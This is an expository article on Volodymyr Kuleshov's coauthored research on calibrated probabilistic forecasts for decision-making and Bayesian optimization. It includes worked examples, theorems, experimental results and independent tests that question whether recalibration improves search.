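# Volodymyr Kuleshov on calibration for decision-making and Bayesian optimization

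## Calibration and the argument that decisions need it

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Meteorologists and statisticians have long judged forecasts by this standard, and machine learning researchers adopted it because neural networks often produce very inaccurate probabilities. Volodymyr Kuleshov, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, argues in a series of coauthored papers that models used to choose actions should be calibrated, and that correcting their probabilities after training leads to better choices.

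Kuleshov is an assistant professor who now works mainly on generative modelling and its uses in science and health, according to his speaker biography for NYU's *CDS Colloquium* (2026). The calibration papers in ML Anthology's publication list, *Kuleshov, Volodymyr*, date from 2015 to 2025. All but the earliest have Stefano Ermon of Stanford or Shachi Deshpande of Cornell Tech as a co-author.

### What the terms mean

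For a yes-or-no event, a forecast is a single probability. For a numerical outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure next month, it is a whole distribution, which one can write as a function $F(y)$: the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. The $p$-th quantile of the forecast, $F^{-1}(p)$, is the value that the outcome should stay below with probability $p$. A model has *quantile calibration* if, over all cases, a fraction $p$ of outcomes falls below the predicted $p$-th quantile, whatever $p$ one picks:

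$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\{y_t \le F_t^{-1}(p)\}\;\to\; p \quad \text{for all } p\in[0,1]$$

Here $T$ is the number of cases, which grows without limit, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Because the average runs over all cases together, errors in one group of patients can cancel opposite errors in another, and the model still counts as calibrated.

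*Sharpness* is how narrow or definite a forecast is, whether or not it is right. A forecast of 99% is sharp, and so is a blood pressure forecast of "between 128 and 131". A *proper scoring rule*, usually called a "proper loss" in Kuleshov's papers, is a score for probabilistic forecasts that is best, on average, when the forecaster states the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0 (lower is better). Any proper score splits into a calibration part and a sharpness part, so a model with perfect information would do well on both. Real models fall short, and Kuleshov's papers examine which property matters more to someone who has to act on the forecast.

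### Correcting a trained model

Few models are calibrated after training. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give a simple method for recalibrating numerical forecasts, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities without changing the model. The method needs a set of past cases with known outcomes, preferably ones the model did not train on. For each case, it computes $F_t(y_t)$, the probability that the model gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. Then, for each level $p$, it calculates the fraction of cases in which this probability is at most $p$, which is how often outcomes fell below the predicted $p$-th quantile. Finally, it fits an increasing curve $R$, the *recalibrator*, from the stated levels to the observed fractions, and replaces $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$ for every new forecast $F$.

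Suppose a hospital's model predicts blood pressure, and in 1,000 past cases only 700 outcomes fell below the predicted 90% quantile. Then $R(0.9)=0.7$, so the quantile the model labels 90% should be labeled 70%. Suppose also that $R(0.98)=0.9$, meaning that 90% of outcomes fell below the predicted 98% quantile. Recalibration then uses the model's 98% quantile as the new 90% quantile. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 130 and standard deviation 10 for a new patient, recalibration moves the 90% quantile from 142.8 to 150.5.

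Recalibration lowered a neural network's calibration error on all eight standard datasets, and that of Bayesian linear regression on six of them. Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibration only with enough data, and only if past and future cases come independently from the same source. They also warn that forecasts can become less sharp, as happens in the hospital example, where the forecast had been too narrow. Because the recalibration curve takes only the stated probability as input, two patients with the same forecast before recalibration still share a forecast after it.

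### The expected-loss argument

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, put the case for calibration through a doctor who sees a stream of patients. For each patient $x$, a model $M$ supplies a distribution over the outcome $y$. Write $\ell(y,a,x)$ for the loss if the doctor takes action $a$ and the outcome turns out to be $y$. Standard decision theory tells the doctor to take the action with the lowest expected loss under the model:

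$$a(x)=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(x)}[\ell(y,a,x)], \qquad \hat\ell(x)=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(x)}[\ell(y,a,x)]$$

The doctor's expected loss, $\hat\ell(x)$, is a sum of losses weighted by probabilities, so wrong probabilities generally give a wrong sum. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an action that leads to either a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth −1. If the true chance of the good state is 80%, the action is worth 0.6 on average, but a model that puts the chance at 60% values it at 0.2. Anyone who trusts that model would choose a guaranteed 0.4 over the action and end up 0.2 worse off on average. Kuleshov and co-authors add that overconfidence discourages the exploration of unfamiliar options. This matters most in Bayesian optimization, the search for the minimum of an unknown function that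 takes a lot of time or money to evaluate.

The formal version is a theorem that appears both in the doctor paper and in Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*. It assumes quantile calibration and a loss that is never negative and is monotonic in the outcome, meaning that it only rises or only falls as $y$ grows. Then, for any $r>1$,

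$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\big[\ell(y_t,a(x_t),x_t)\ge r\,\hat\ell(x_t)\big]\le \frac{1}{r}$$

In words, the realised loss is at least $r$ times the predicted loss in at most $1/r$ of cases in the long run. The predicted loss must be above zero, because otherwise the condition in brackets holds trivially. With $r=3$, at most a third of the doctor's patients have a loss three or more times the predicted one. This bound is loose, but it holds even if the patients are not independent of one another or don't come from a stable population, as long as the forecasts stay calibrated.

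To prove this, suppose that the loss rises with $y$ and that the outcome $y'$ brings a loss at least three times the predicted one. The predicted loss is an average over the forecast distribution, and outcomes of $y'$ or higher each have a loss of at least $\ell(y')$. If the model had given those outcomes more than a third of the probability, their contribution alone would exceed the whole average. So $y'$ must lie in the top third of the forecast. This step is Markov's inequality, and it concerns only the model's own distribution. If the model is calibrated, actual outcomes land in the top third of their forecasts exactly one third of the time, so losses at least three times the predicted ones occur no more often than that.

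The argument requires the loss to rise with the outcome at every step or fall with it at every step, and in the appendix to the 2024 paper, Deshpande and colleagues treat these as separate cases. If the loss rises with the outcome for some patients and falls for others, the same reasoning yields only $2/r$. At $r=3$, bad surprises can then come from the top third of some forecasts and the bottom third of others, so the guarantee weakens from a third of patients to two thirds. Medicine has many such cases, because the doctor's own choice can reverse the direction. For example, a patient on a drug that lowers blood pressure is harmed if the pressure turns out low, while a patient without the drug is harmed if it turns out high.

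### Accurate losses and good choices

The theorem limits how often the loss is much higher than predicted, but it does not show that the doctor chose well. The proof never assumes that $a(x)$ is the best action, so the same inequality would hold for a doctor who always picked the treatment with the *highest* predicted loss.

A forecast can also be calibrated without being informative. Kuleshov and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a forecast which gives everyone the population average is calibrated but of little use, and *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) includes an example that shows the same thing. As an invented example of the loss this can cause, suppose that 20 of 100 patients have a disease. Treatment costs 1 unit per patient and an untreated case costs 4, so treating a patient has the lower expected cost when the probability of disease is above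 25%.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score | Who gets treatment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | Yes | 0.160 | No one | 80 |
| 60% for the sick, 5% for the healthy | No | 0.034 | The 20 sick | 20 |
| 25.7% for the sick, 24.9% for the healthy | No | 0.160 | The 20 sick | 20 |

With the blanket 20% forecast, the doctor correctly expects a loss of 0.8 per patient, but this is four times the loss that the best decisions would give. The forecast of 60% and 5% is miscalibrated, yet it leads to the right treatment for everybody because the errors don't move any patient's forecast across the 25% threshold. Malik and colleagues concede more generally that uncalibrated forecasts can still work if they rank the available actions correctly.

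This affects how strongly one can state the claim, and the papers' wording changed over time. In 2019 Malik and colleagues wrote that it is "much better to be calibrated than sharp", but in a passage that compared forecasts with the same proper score. In February 2023, Deshpande and Kuleshov repeated the phrase without that qualification in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*. The first two rows of the table show that it is false as a general rule. By 2024, with Charles Marx as a third author, the claim was limited to a preference for calibration "among models that attain a given proper loss". The first two rows are not a counterexample to this version, because their Brier scores are far apart.

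Even the narrower claim is only a rule of thumb. The third forecast in the table is miscalibrated and has the same Brier score as the blanket 20%, yet it leads to the right treatment for everyone. The example is contrived, since it works only because the 25% threshold falls between the forecast's two numbers, and a doctor facing different costs would gain nothing from it. Someone who doesn't know in advance which decisions a forecast will inform therefore has some reason to prefer the calibrated one.

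The mathematical claims also became more modest. Deshpande and Kuleshov's 2023 text included a theorem that under quantile calibration, the average prediction of any non-negative monotonic quantity equals its true average. This is false as stated. Suppose a model predicts hospital stays spread evenly over 0 to 2 days for half the patients and over 0 to 20 days for the rest, but the actual stays are spread evenly over 0 to 1 day for the first group and 10 to 20 days for the second. Outcomes fall in the lower half of the forecast range in the first group and the upper half in the second, so across all patients every quantile has the right share of outcomes below it. Yet the average predicted stay is 5.5 days and the true average is 7.75. The formal analysis in the body of the 2024 paper contains only the $1/r$ bound, which this example does not contradict.

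### Early tests

Kuleshov and colleagues first tested calibration in decision-making in 2018, in a small simulation of grocery stores that ordered a perishable item based on a sales forecast. Profits were $61,690 with their recalibrated model, compared with $60,894 and $60,082 with two other ways of obtaining uncertainty estimates from neural networks. The comparison did not include the same model without recalibration, so it cannot isolate the effect of recalibration.

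Malik and colleagues ran the proper comparison a year later, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. They held back part of the program's experience, fitted a recalibrator to it, and planned with the corrected model. Their simplest test used *contextual bandits*, in which a program repeatedly receives some information about the situation, picks one of several options, and learns the reward of that option only. The algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that rewards depend linearly on the information and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. Over 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten trials, recalibration made no difference on two synthetic problems, one of them built to satisfy the linear assumption. It helped on four real datasets, where the assumption may fail, though on a mushroom dataset the gain was within the margins of error.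 Total reward rose from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest cover data. These results fit the argument, since recalibration should help only when the model is wrong. On census data, however, the recalibrated program still earned only about half of the possible 1,200. Malik and colleagues attributed the shortfall on the real datasets to the linear models, which recalibration does not replace.

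The second test returned to inventory, using the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The model learned from sales between January 2014 and May 2016, and the planner placed orders for June to August 2016. The loss was the number of units wasted plus the number that customers wanted but could not get.

| | Wasted | Out of stock | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recalibration | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
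| With recalibration | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Rule of thumb (stock 1.5 times expected demand) | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

The total fell by 18% on these figures, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%. The uncorrected planner ordered too little. Recalibration more than doubled the waste but nearly halved the shortages. This is a good trade-off if both matter equally, but less so for a shop that cares more about waste.

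In the third test, on simulated robots, the recalibrated program did at least as well as the uncorrected one on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure learns to run, it came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. The cause is harder to identify in this test. On another task, balancing a pole on a cart, Malik and colleagues found that the recalibrated model was also more accurate and had tighter uncertainty bounds, and any of these changes could have improved the planning. None of the 2019 experiments held the proper score fixed while varying calibration, as a test of the later, narrower claim would require.

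### Which calibration is enough

Other theorists have since worked out when a decision-maker can safely treat a forecast as the truth. Full calibration is enough. It requires that, among all cases given the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that one can then act on the forecast as if it were the best possible prediction. But Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of outcome classes. They proposed *decision calibration* instead, which requires only that a chosen set of decision-makers be unable to tell the forecast from the truth. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) restates this as a requirement that the estimated expected loss equal the true one for every loss function and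 every decision rule in the set. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), this weaker condition is enough to make taking the forecast at face value minimax-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in the worst case consistent with the calibration guarantee.

Related work measures the harm from imperfect calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the Calibration Decision Loss, the most that anyone could lose by trusting the forecast in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces the first measure that both bounds the harm to every decision-maker and can be estimated from samples at a nearly optimal rate.

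Quantile calibration, the form in the $1/r$ bound, is weaker than full calibration and does not guarantee decision calibration. The hospital-stay example passes the quantile test, but a manager who pays for each day would budget for 5.5 days per patient and pay for 7.75. Deshpande and colleagues say in the doctor paper that their calibration is an average over all cases. They explain that they settled on it because the stricter version for numerical outcomes would be PPAD-hard, which puts it in a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

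## Bayesian optimization: the recalibration method and the authors' experiments

In Bayesian optimization, the budget often allows only a few dozen evaluations of the unknown function $f$. A typical case is tuning a neural network, where the input $x$ is a choice of settings, such as the learning rate, and $f(x)$ is the network's error after training. Each evaluation of $f$ therefore requires training a network from scratch.

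The search starts by evaluating $f$ at a few points, often chosen at random. It then repeatedly fits a surrogate model to all results so far, scores candidate points with an acquisition function, evaluates $f$ at the best-scoring point, and adds the result to the data.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution for $f(x)$ at every $x$. It relies on a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how strongly the values of $f$ at two points should be related. With a prior mean of zero and no noise, the forecast at $x$ has

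$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed values, $K$ the kernel values between evaluated points, and $\mathbf{k}$ those between $x$ and the evaluated points. The observed values do not appear in the formula for $\sigma$. A surprising result therefore does not widen the forecasts by itself, although it can do so indirectly when the software refits the kernel's parameters. If the kernel assumes a smoother function than the real one, the model is overconfident.

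### What overconfidence does to the choice of point

Three acquisition functions are common. *Probability of improvement* is the model's probability that $f(x)$ falls below $y_{\min}$, the lowest value found so far. *Expected improvement* also takes account of the size of the gain: it is the average amount by which $f(x)$ would undercut $y_{\min}$, with zero for the cases where it doesn't. Peter Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes it as the most commonly used of all acquisition functions. The *lower confidence bound* is an optimistic guess, the mean minus $\gamma$ standard deviations, and the search goes where this guess is lowest. (For maximization one uses the upper bound instead, and the papers often write "UCB" for both.) With $z=(y_{\min}-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal,

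$$\mathrm{PI}=\Phi(z),\qquad \mathrm{EI}=\sigma\,[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)],\qquad \mathrm{LCB}=\mu-\gamma\sigma$$

As an invented example, let the best value so far be −1. One candidate is close to the best point and has a predicted mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Another is in an unexplored region and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the model is overconfident and both standard deviations should be twice as large.

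| | Nearby point | Unexplored point | Search picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement, overconfident | 15.9% | 2.3% | Nearby |
| Probability of improvement, corrected | 30.9% | 15.9% | Nearby |
| Expected improvement, overconfident | 0.008 | 0.004 | Nearby |
| Expected improvement, corrected | 0.040 | 0.083 | Unexplored |
| Lower confidence bound ($\gamma=2$), overconfident | −1.1 | −1.0 | Nearby |
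| Lower confidence bound ($\gamma=2$), corrected | −1.3 | −2.0 | Unexplored |

Overconfidence keeps the search near points it has already evaluated, and recalibration makes it explore under two of the three rules. Under the third, probability of improvement, the choice stays the same whatever the numbers, because recalibration applies one increasing curve to the forecasts at all points. The point with the highest probability of improvement before recalibration therefore still has the highest afterwards. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), in *Calibration Improves Bayesian Optimization*, argue that calibrated probabilities of improvement better reflect the value of exploring a region. This is true of the probabilities, but the search uses only their order.

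For the lower confidence bound, doubling every standard deviation has the same effect as doubling $\gamma$. Recalibrating a Gaussian process in this way therefore amounts to setting $\gamma$ from the data instead of by hand, which is convenient because nobody knows the right $\gamma$ in advance.

### The Forrester function

The papers' main illustration is a standard one-dimensional test function, $f(x)=(6x-2)^2\sin(12x-4)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is −6.02, at $x=0.757$, according to *One-dimensional (1D) Forrester et al. (2008) Function*, a page from the UQTestFuns software library of test functions. The function also has a much shallower local minimum of −0.986 at $x=0.143$.

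In the 2021 example, the three starting points all miss the region from 0.6 to 0.9, which contains the deep minimum. The Gaussian process fitted to them is flat across that region and has narrow intervals there, so the lower confidence bound is never low enough for the search to evaluate a point in it. The search stays at the local minimum, which is near 0.2 according to the paper. The recalibrated search begins from the same three points. Around the fourth step, the recalibrator detects that the intervals have been too narrow and widens them everywhere. The bound between 0.6 and 0.9 drops, and the search evaluates a point there and soon finds the deep minimum. In the 2024 paper's version of the example, the widening comes after step 12.

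Deshpande and Kuleshov saw similar behavior in many repetitions, but when the starting points fell near the deep minimum, the two searches did about equally well. A recalibrator learns only from points that the search has evaluated, so it helps with exploration only if the model is also overconfident in unvisited regions, as it happens to be in this example.

### Recalibrating from a handful of points

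Bayesian optimization tries to limit the number of evaluations of $f$, and setting cases aside for recalibration would require more of them. The 2021 method therefore reuses the existing points through leave-one-out cross-validation. It removes one of the $N$ evaluated points, fits the surrogate to the other $N-1$, and forecasts the value at the removed point. Repeating this for every point gives $N$ forecasts with known outcomes, and the method fits the recalibrator to them as in 2018.

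The search repeats this procedure after every evaluation. In the 2021 implementation, the recalibrator is a second Gaussian process that changes only the standard deviation of each forecast. Fitting the surrogate $N$ extra times per step usually takes very little computing time compared with training a neural network.

A bigger difficulty is the small amount of data. With ten independent points, the observed fraction below a perfectly calibrated 90% quantile would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. But the points are not independent, because the search uses earlier results to choose each one. Deshpande and Kuleshov acknowledge this and reply that the algorithm works in practice. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) objects that Bayesian optimization rarely supplies the large, independent samples that the 2018 guarantee requires.

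### Updating each quantile online

The 2024 paper by Deshpande and colleagues answers the objection with online learning, a branch of machine learning whose guarantees hold for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks. For each target level $p$, the algorithm keeps a number $q_t$, the level of the model's own quantile that it will present as the $p$-th quantile at step $t$. It starts from $q_1=0$ and applies online gradient descent, which here comes down to a simple rule:

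$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(p-o_t),\qquad o_t=\mathbb{I}\{y_t\le F_t^{-1}(q_t)\}$$

The user picks a positive step size $\eta$. With $p=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$, $q$ rises by 0.09 whenever an outcome lands above the presented quantile and falls by 0.01 whenever one lands below it. The rises and falls cancel only if nine outcomes land below the quantile for each one above it, as a 90% quantile requires.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After $T$ of them, $q_{T+1}$ equals $\eta$ times the sum of all the differences $p-o_t$, so the gap between the observed fraction and $p$ is $|q_{T+1}|/(\eta T)$. And $q$ cannot drift far. By convention, a level above 1 means a quantile of plus infinity, so the next outcome is bound to land below it and $q$ comes down again. A level below 0 means minus infinity, which pushes $q$ back up. Hence $q$ stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and

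$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}o_t-p\right|\le\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}$$

For a search of 25 steps, the bound is 0.08 with $\eta=1$ and 0.44 with $\eta=0.1$. With the looser bound, as few as 46% of outcomes could fall below the "90% quantile". The small step size is also a drawback in short searches because $q$ starts at 0 and rises by at most 0.09 at a time. It therefore needs at least ten evaluations to reach the model's own 90% quantile, even if the model was already calibrated.

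A large $\eta$ gives a tighter bound, and Deshpande and colleagues say their result holds as $\eta$ goes to infinity, which they list as an advantage over an earlier method. But uninformative forecasts can then meet the bound. With $p=0.9$, $\eta=10$ and normal forecasts, $q$ starts at 0, where the quantile is minus infinity. The outcome is above it, so $q$ jumps to 9. For the next nine steps the quantile is plus infinity, every outcome is below it, and $q$ falls by 1 each step until it reaches 0 and the cycle repeats. Exactly 90% of outcomes fall below the presented quantile, whatever $f$ is. This quantile can't guide a search because it is the same at every candidate point.

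The bound also applies only to the points that the search evaluates. Exploration depends on forecasts for points the search has not evaluated, and those could still be as overconfident as before without violating the theorem.

The guarantee does not cover the procedure used in the experiments. The theorem applies to forecasts made before each outcome is observed. Because searches are short, Deshpande and colleagues instead build the recalibrator's data by leave-one-out cross-validation, which they call a heuristic. The model that predicts an early point is then trained on later ones, so its forecasts are not the ones the search used.

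### A guarantee against useless forecasts

In the companion paper with the doctor example, Deshpande and colleagues address the problem of empty forecasts by requiring the corrected forecasts to be both calibrated and almost as accurate as the original model's, on any sequence of data. They measure accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that adds up, over all thresholds $z$, the squared gap between the forecast $F(z)$ and the ideal forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. Forecasts that alternate between infinite quantiles would score very badly.

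Their algorithm divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into narrow bands and gives each band its own correction routine. Suppose the model puts the chance of a value below −2 at 12%. The routine for the band around 12% then replaces this figure with one based on how often outcomes have landed that low in their forecasts. The routines have to randomize their answers slightly, since no deterministic algorithm can stay calibrated in this sense against an adversary. On average, the corrected forecasts score worse than the original ones by less than

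$$NB\,R_T+\frac{2B}{N}$$

where $B$ is the width of the range of outcomes, $N$ sets how finely the routines round their probabilities, and $R_T$ is a bound on the routines' calibration error that shrinks with time. A finer grid reduces the second term but makes the first take longer to fade, so the promise is again about the long run.

The authors tested the algorithm in Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process model and the lower confidence bound as the acquisition function. They used three starting points and five runs per function. Lower values are better, and standard errors are in parentheses.

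| Function | Uncalibrated | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 dimensions | 9.925 (3.502) | 8.313 (3.403) |
| Six-hump camel, 2 dimensions | −0.378 (0.146) | −1.029 (0.002) |
| Ackley, 10 dimensions | 14.638 (0.591) | 10.867 (2.343) |
| Alpine, 10 dimensions | 13.911 (1.846) | 12.163 (1.555) |

Recalibration gave better results on all four functions, but the improvement is clearly larger than the noise only on the six-hump camel function. These runs also used leave-one-out cross-validation, so the paper's guarantees don't apply to them either.

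### Results on test functions

The 2024 paper has the larger set of experiments. The surrogate is again a Gaussian process, and the results are averages over five repetitions. The table gives the lowest value found, with the paper's error bars in parentheses. Ackley and Alpine both have a true minimum of 0.

| Method | Forrester | Ackley, 2 dimensions | Alpine, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | −0.986 (0.001) | 12.359 (2.439) | 15.506 (1.275) |
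| Recalibrated | −4.983 (0.894) | 5.998 (2.314) | 12.537 (0.909) |
| Output warping | −6.021 (0.000) | 10.459 (3.365) | 13.531 (2.127) |
| Ensemble of five Gaussian processes | −3.891 (1.098) | 6.011 (2.544) | 16.677 (1.699) |

On Forrester, the uncalibrated search evidently ended in the local minimum every time. The recalibrated average is roughly what four runs that found the global minimum and one that got stuck would produce. Recalibration also did better in four of five runs on Ackley and three of five on Alpine. With so few runs, these results are suggestive at best, since a fair coin lands heads at least four times in five tosses about 19% of the time.

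Output warping transforms the observed values so that a Gaussian process fits them better. On the Forrester function, it found the true minimum and beat recalibration in every run, but its average was worse on the other two functions. Widening the intervals of a badly fitting model frees a search that is stuck, but on Forrester a better-fitting model kept the search from getting stuck.

These numbers are identical to those in the 2023 version by Deshpande and Kuleshov, which used the 2018 recalibrator. They therefore provide little evidence about online gradient descent in particular and are better read as a test of recalibration by cross-validation.

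The authors also ran seven more functions for 25 steps from three random starting points. They count four as improved (Cosines, McCormick, Powers and Ackley), two as about the same, and one, Cross-in-Tray, as worse. On Cross-in-Tray, recalibration did better in only one run in five, which they attribute to sharp edges that a Gaussian process models poorly. The McCormick result is mixed, because the uncalibrated search made faster progress early on.

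All seven comparisons used probability of improvement. Under that rule, a single increasing recalibration curve cannot change which point is chosen, so searches with and without recalibration should have followed the same path from the same starting points. The differences must come from chance or from a detail of the implementation, such as the software widening some forecasts proportionally more than others. They only weakly support the idea that better-calibrated probabilities improve the search.

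### When the advantage disappears

A sensitivity analysis on the Forrester function varies one choice at a time. Each figure is the share of the five runs in which the recalibrated search did best.

| Choice | Recalibrated search best |
|---|---|
| 3 random starting points | 80% |
| 4 random starting points | 80% |
| 7 starting points | 40% |
| 10 starting points | 40% |
| 4 starting points, Sobol design | 60% |
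| 4 starting points, Latin hypercube design | 20% |

Sobol and Latin hypercube designs spread the starting points over the range instead of drawing them at random. The advantage of recalibration shrank or vanished when the starting points were more numerous or better spread, presumably because the search was then less likely to miss the deep minimum. The shares may also overstate this advantage, because the paper counts a competing method as worse whenever it fails to find a lower minimum. Ties therefore count as wins for recalibration, and the recalibrated method scores 100% against itself.

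The method is robust to some of the choices Deshpande and colleagues varied, such as the type of recalibrator, but not to the starting points, though they read the analysis as a sign of good robustness. Someone who can run a few more initial evaluations, or simply space them out, may get much of the same benefit without recalibration. This is harder in many dimensions, where a handful of points cannot cover the space, but they report that recalibration also helps less there.

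### Tuning real models

The experiments closest to practical use involved tuning three machine learning models, with expected improvement as the acquisition function and five random starting points. Two of the models were image classifiers with six settings each, such as batch size and learning rate. On CIFAR10 (small photographs of objects and animals), the recalibrated search ended with a lower average error after 50 steps and reached that level in about half as many steps. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it brought no significant improvement but was no worse on average.

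The third model was online LDA, which sorts documents into topics. The search adjusted three settings, trained the model on 11,000 newsgroup posts, and measured how well it predicted the words in 2,200 others. Recalibration gave better results on average, but the error bars overlapped heavily. The authors therefore also plotted the difference between the two searches in individual runs, and the recalibrated search did better most of the time.

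## Independent tests of calibration in Bayesian optimization

Deshpande and Kuleshov's experiments used about five runs per problem. Jonathan Foldager, Mikkel Jordahn and two colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark ran a much larger test for *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, the 2023 paper in which they objected to recalibrating from small, dependent samples. They used 128 synthetic functions with one to ten inputs, each with 20 random seeds, and six tuning problems for real machine learning models, each with 100 seeds. Every search began with ten random points and continued for 90 steps.

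They compared five surrogate models: a Gaussian process, a random forest, a deep ensemble, and a small and a large Bayesian neural network. A random forest averages many decision trees. The deep ensemble consisted of ten separately trained neural networks, whose disagreement served as the uncertainty. The Bayesian neural networks put probability distributions on their weights. The acquisition functions were expected improvement, the confidence bound, and Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the surrogate and picks the point where that function is lowest.

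Foldager and colleagues measured calibration error as the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies on 5,000 random test points. They report optimization regret at the end of the search and as a total over all steps, after rescaling each function's values to a standard deviation of 1.

### Do better-calibrated models search better?

Across all the searches, worse calibration was correlated with higher total optimization regret (0.28 on the synthetic functions and 0.42 on the tuning problems). But when Foldager and colleagues controlled for the type of surrogate, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero on the synthetic functions (−0.06) and negative on the tuning problems (−0.24), where worse calibration went with slightly better searches. There was no significant relationship in a further analysis of the tuning problems that also controlled for the problem.

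Much of the overall correlation came from the Bayesian neural networks, which had by far the worst calibration and usually did worse than random search on the synthetic functions. On the tuning problems, deep ensembles had the lowest final optimization regret (0.0013, against 0.0034 for Gaussian processes), even though their calibration error was higher (0.0365 against 0.0142). The calibration errors are squared, so they correspond to typical gaps of about 19 and 12 percentage points.

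Correlations alone can't show whether poor calibration causes poor search. If the Bayesian neural networks searched badly because of their poor calibration, controlling for the type of surrogate would hide that effect. Foldager and colleagues therefore also changed the calibration directly. On the six tuning problems, they multiplied every predicted standard deviation by a constant between 0.0001 and 100 and searched with expected improvement.

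All the models were best calibrated with a multiplier above 1, so they had been overconfident, as Deshpande and Kuleshov assume. But the multiplier that gave the best calibration did not give the best search. Widening the forecasts quickly made the search worse for every surrogate except the large Bayesian neural network, although Gaussian processes improved slightly at first. Narrowing the forecasts did less harm and seemed to help random forests.

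This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a calibrated surrogate is the best one for searching. The test is crude, though, because a single multiplier also sets how much the search explores, and the best amount of exploration depends on the problem. Foldager and colleagues conclude that calibration matters, partly because large changes to the uncertainty hurt performance and partly because better-calibrated models had lower optimization regret overall. The second reason is weak because the association disappeared in their own analysis.

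### Does recalibration help?

The team then repeated the tuning experiments with leave-one-out recalibration, following the 2021 method. The table shows each figure before and after recalibration, averaged over the three acquisition functions.

| Surrogate | Final optimization regret | Total optimization regret | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0034 → 0.0060 | 1.60 → 1.84 | 0.0142 → 0.0149 |
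| Deep ensemble | 0.0013 → 0.0019 | 0.95 → 1.15 | 0.0365 → 0.0418 |
| Random forest | 0.0034 → 0.0029 | 1.17 → 1.19 | 0.0135 → 0.0112 |
| Small Bayesian neural network | 0.0204 → 0.0383 | 3.49 → 4.95 | 0.1030 → 0.0937 |
| Large Bayesian neural network | 0.0157 → 0.0157 | 2.98 → 3.02 | 0.1087 → 0.1071 |

For Gaussian processes, the surrogate in Deshpande and Kuleshov's experiments, recalibration made the search worse by much more than the standard errors and did not improve calibration. Recalibration brought only random forests closer to the optimum by the end of the search, and it did not improve their total. But the absolute differences are small. Even the recalibrated Gaussian process ended within 0.6% of a standard deviation of the optimum, compared with 1.5% for random search. After 100 evaluations, recalibration had little room to improve the results on these problems.

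The paper's January 2023 preprint, which has different experiments, weakens the objection that this result reflects only a failure to calibrate and so isn't evidence about the value of calibration. In 1,000 searches per surrogate on synthetic functions, recalibration lowered the calibration error of all four surrogates. For Gaussian processes, the error fell from 0.017 to 0.012, but total optimization regret rose from 6.8 to 8.9 and final regret barely changed. In a smaller tuning experiment with ten seeds, the recalibrated Gaussian process had worse calibration and lower total regret, though the improvement in regret was within the noise.

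### The small-sample argument

Foldager and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small number of points. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and one checks its $p$-th quantile on $N$ independent outcomes. The number of outcomes below the quantile follows a binomial distribution, so the observed fraction has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

With ten points and $p=0.8$, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 13 percentage points. Even if the predicted quantile is correct, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten outcomes fall below it, and an 11% chance that all ten do. A recalibrator would raise the quantile in the first case and lower it in the second, fitting noise and making a good model worse.

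The same formula gives the calibration error that a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have. Averaged over the 20 levels in the study, it is about 0.016 with ten points, slightly more than the Gaussian process's measured error of 0.0142. So at the start of a search, a recalibrator can hardly distinguish a typical Gaussian process from a perfectly calibrated one. With a hundred points, this apparent error would be ten times smaller if the points were independent. Points from a search are not independent, and Foldager and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse.

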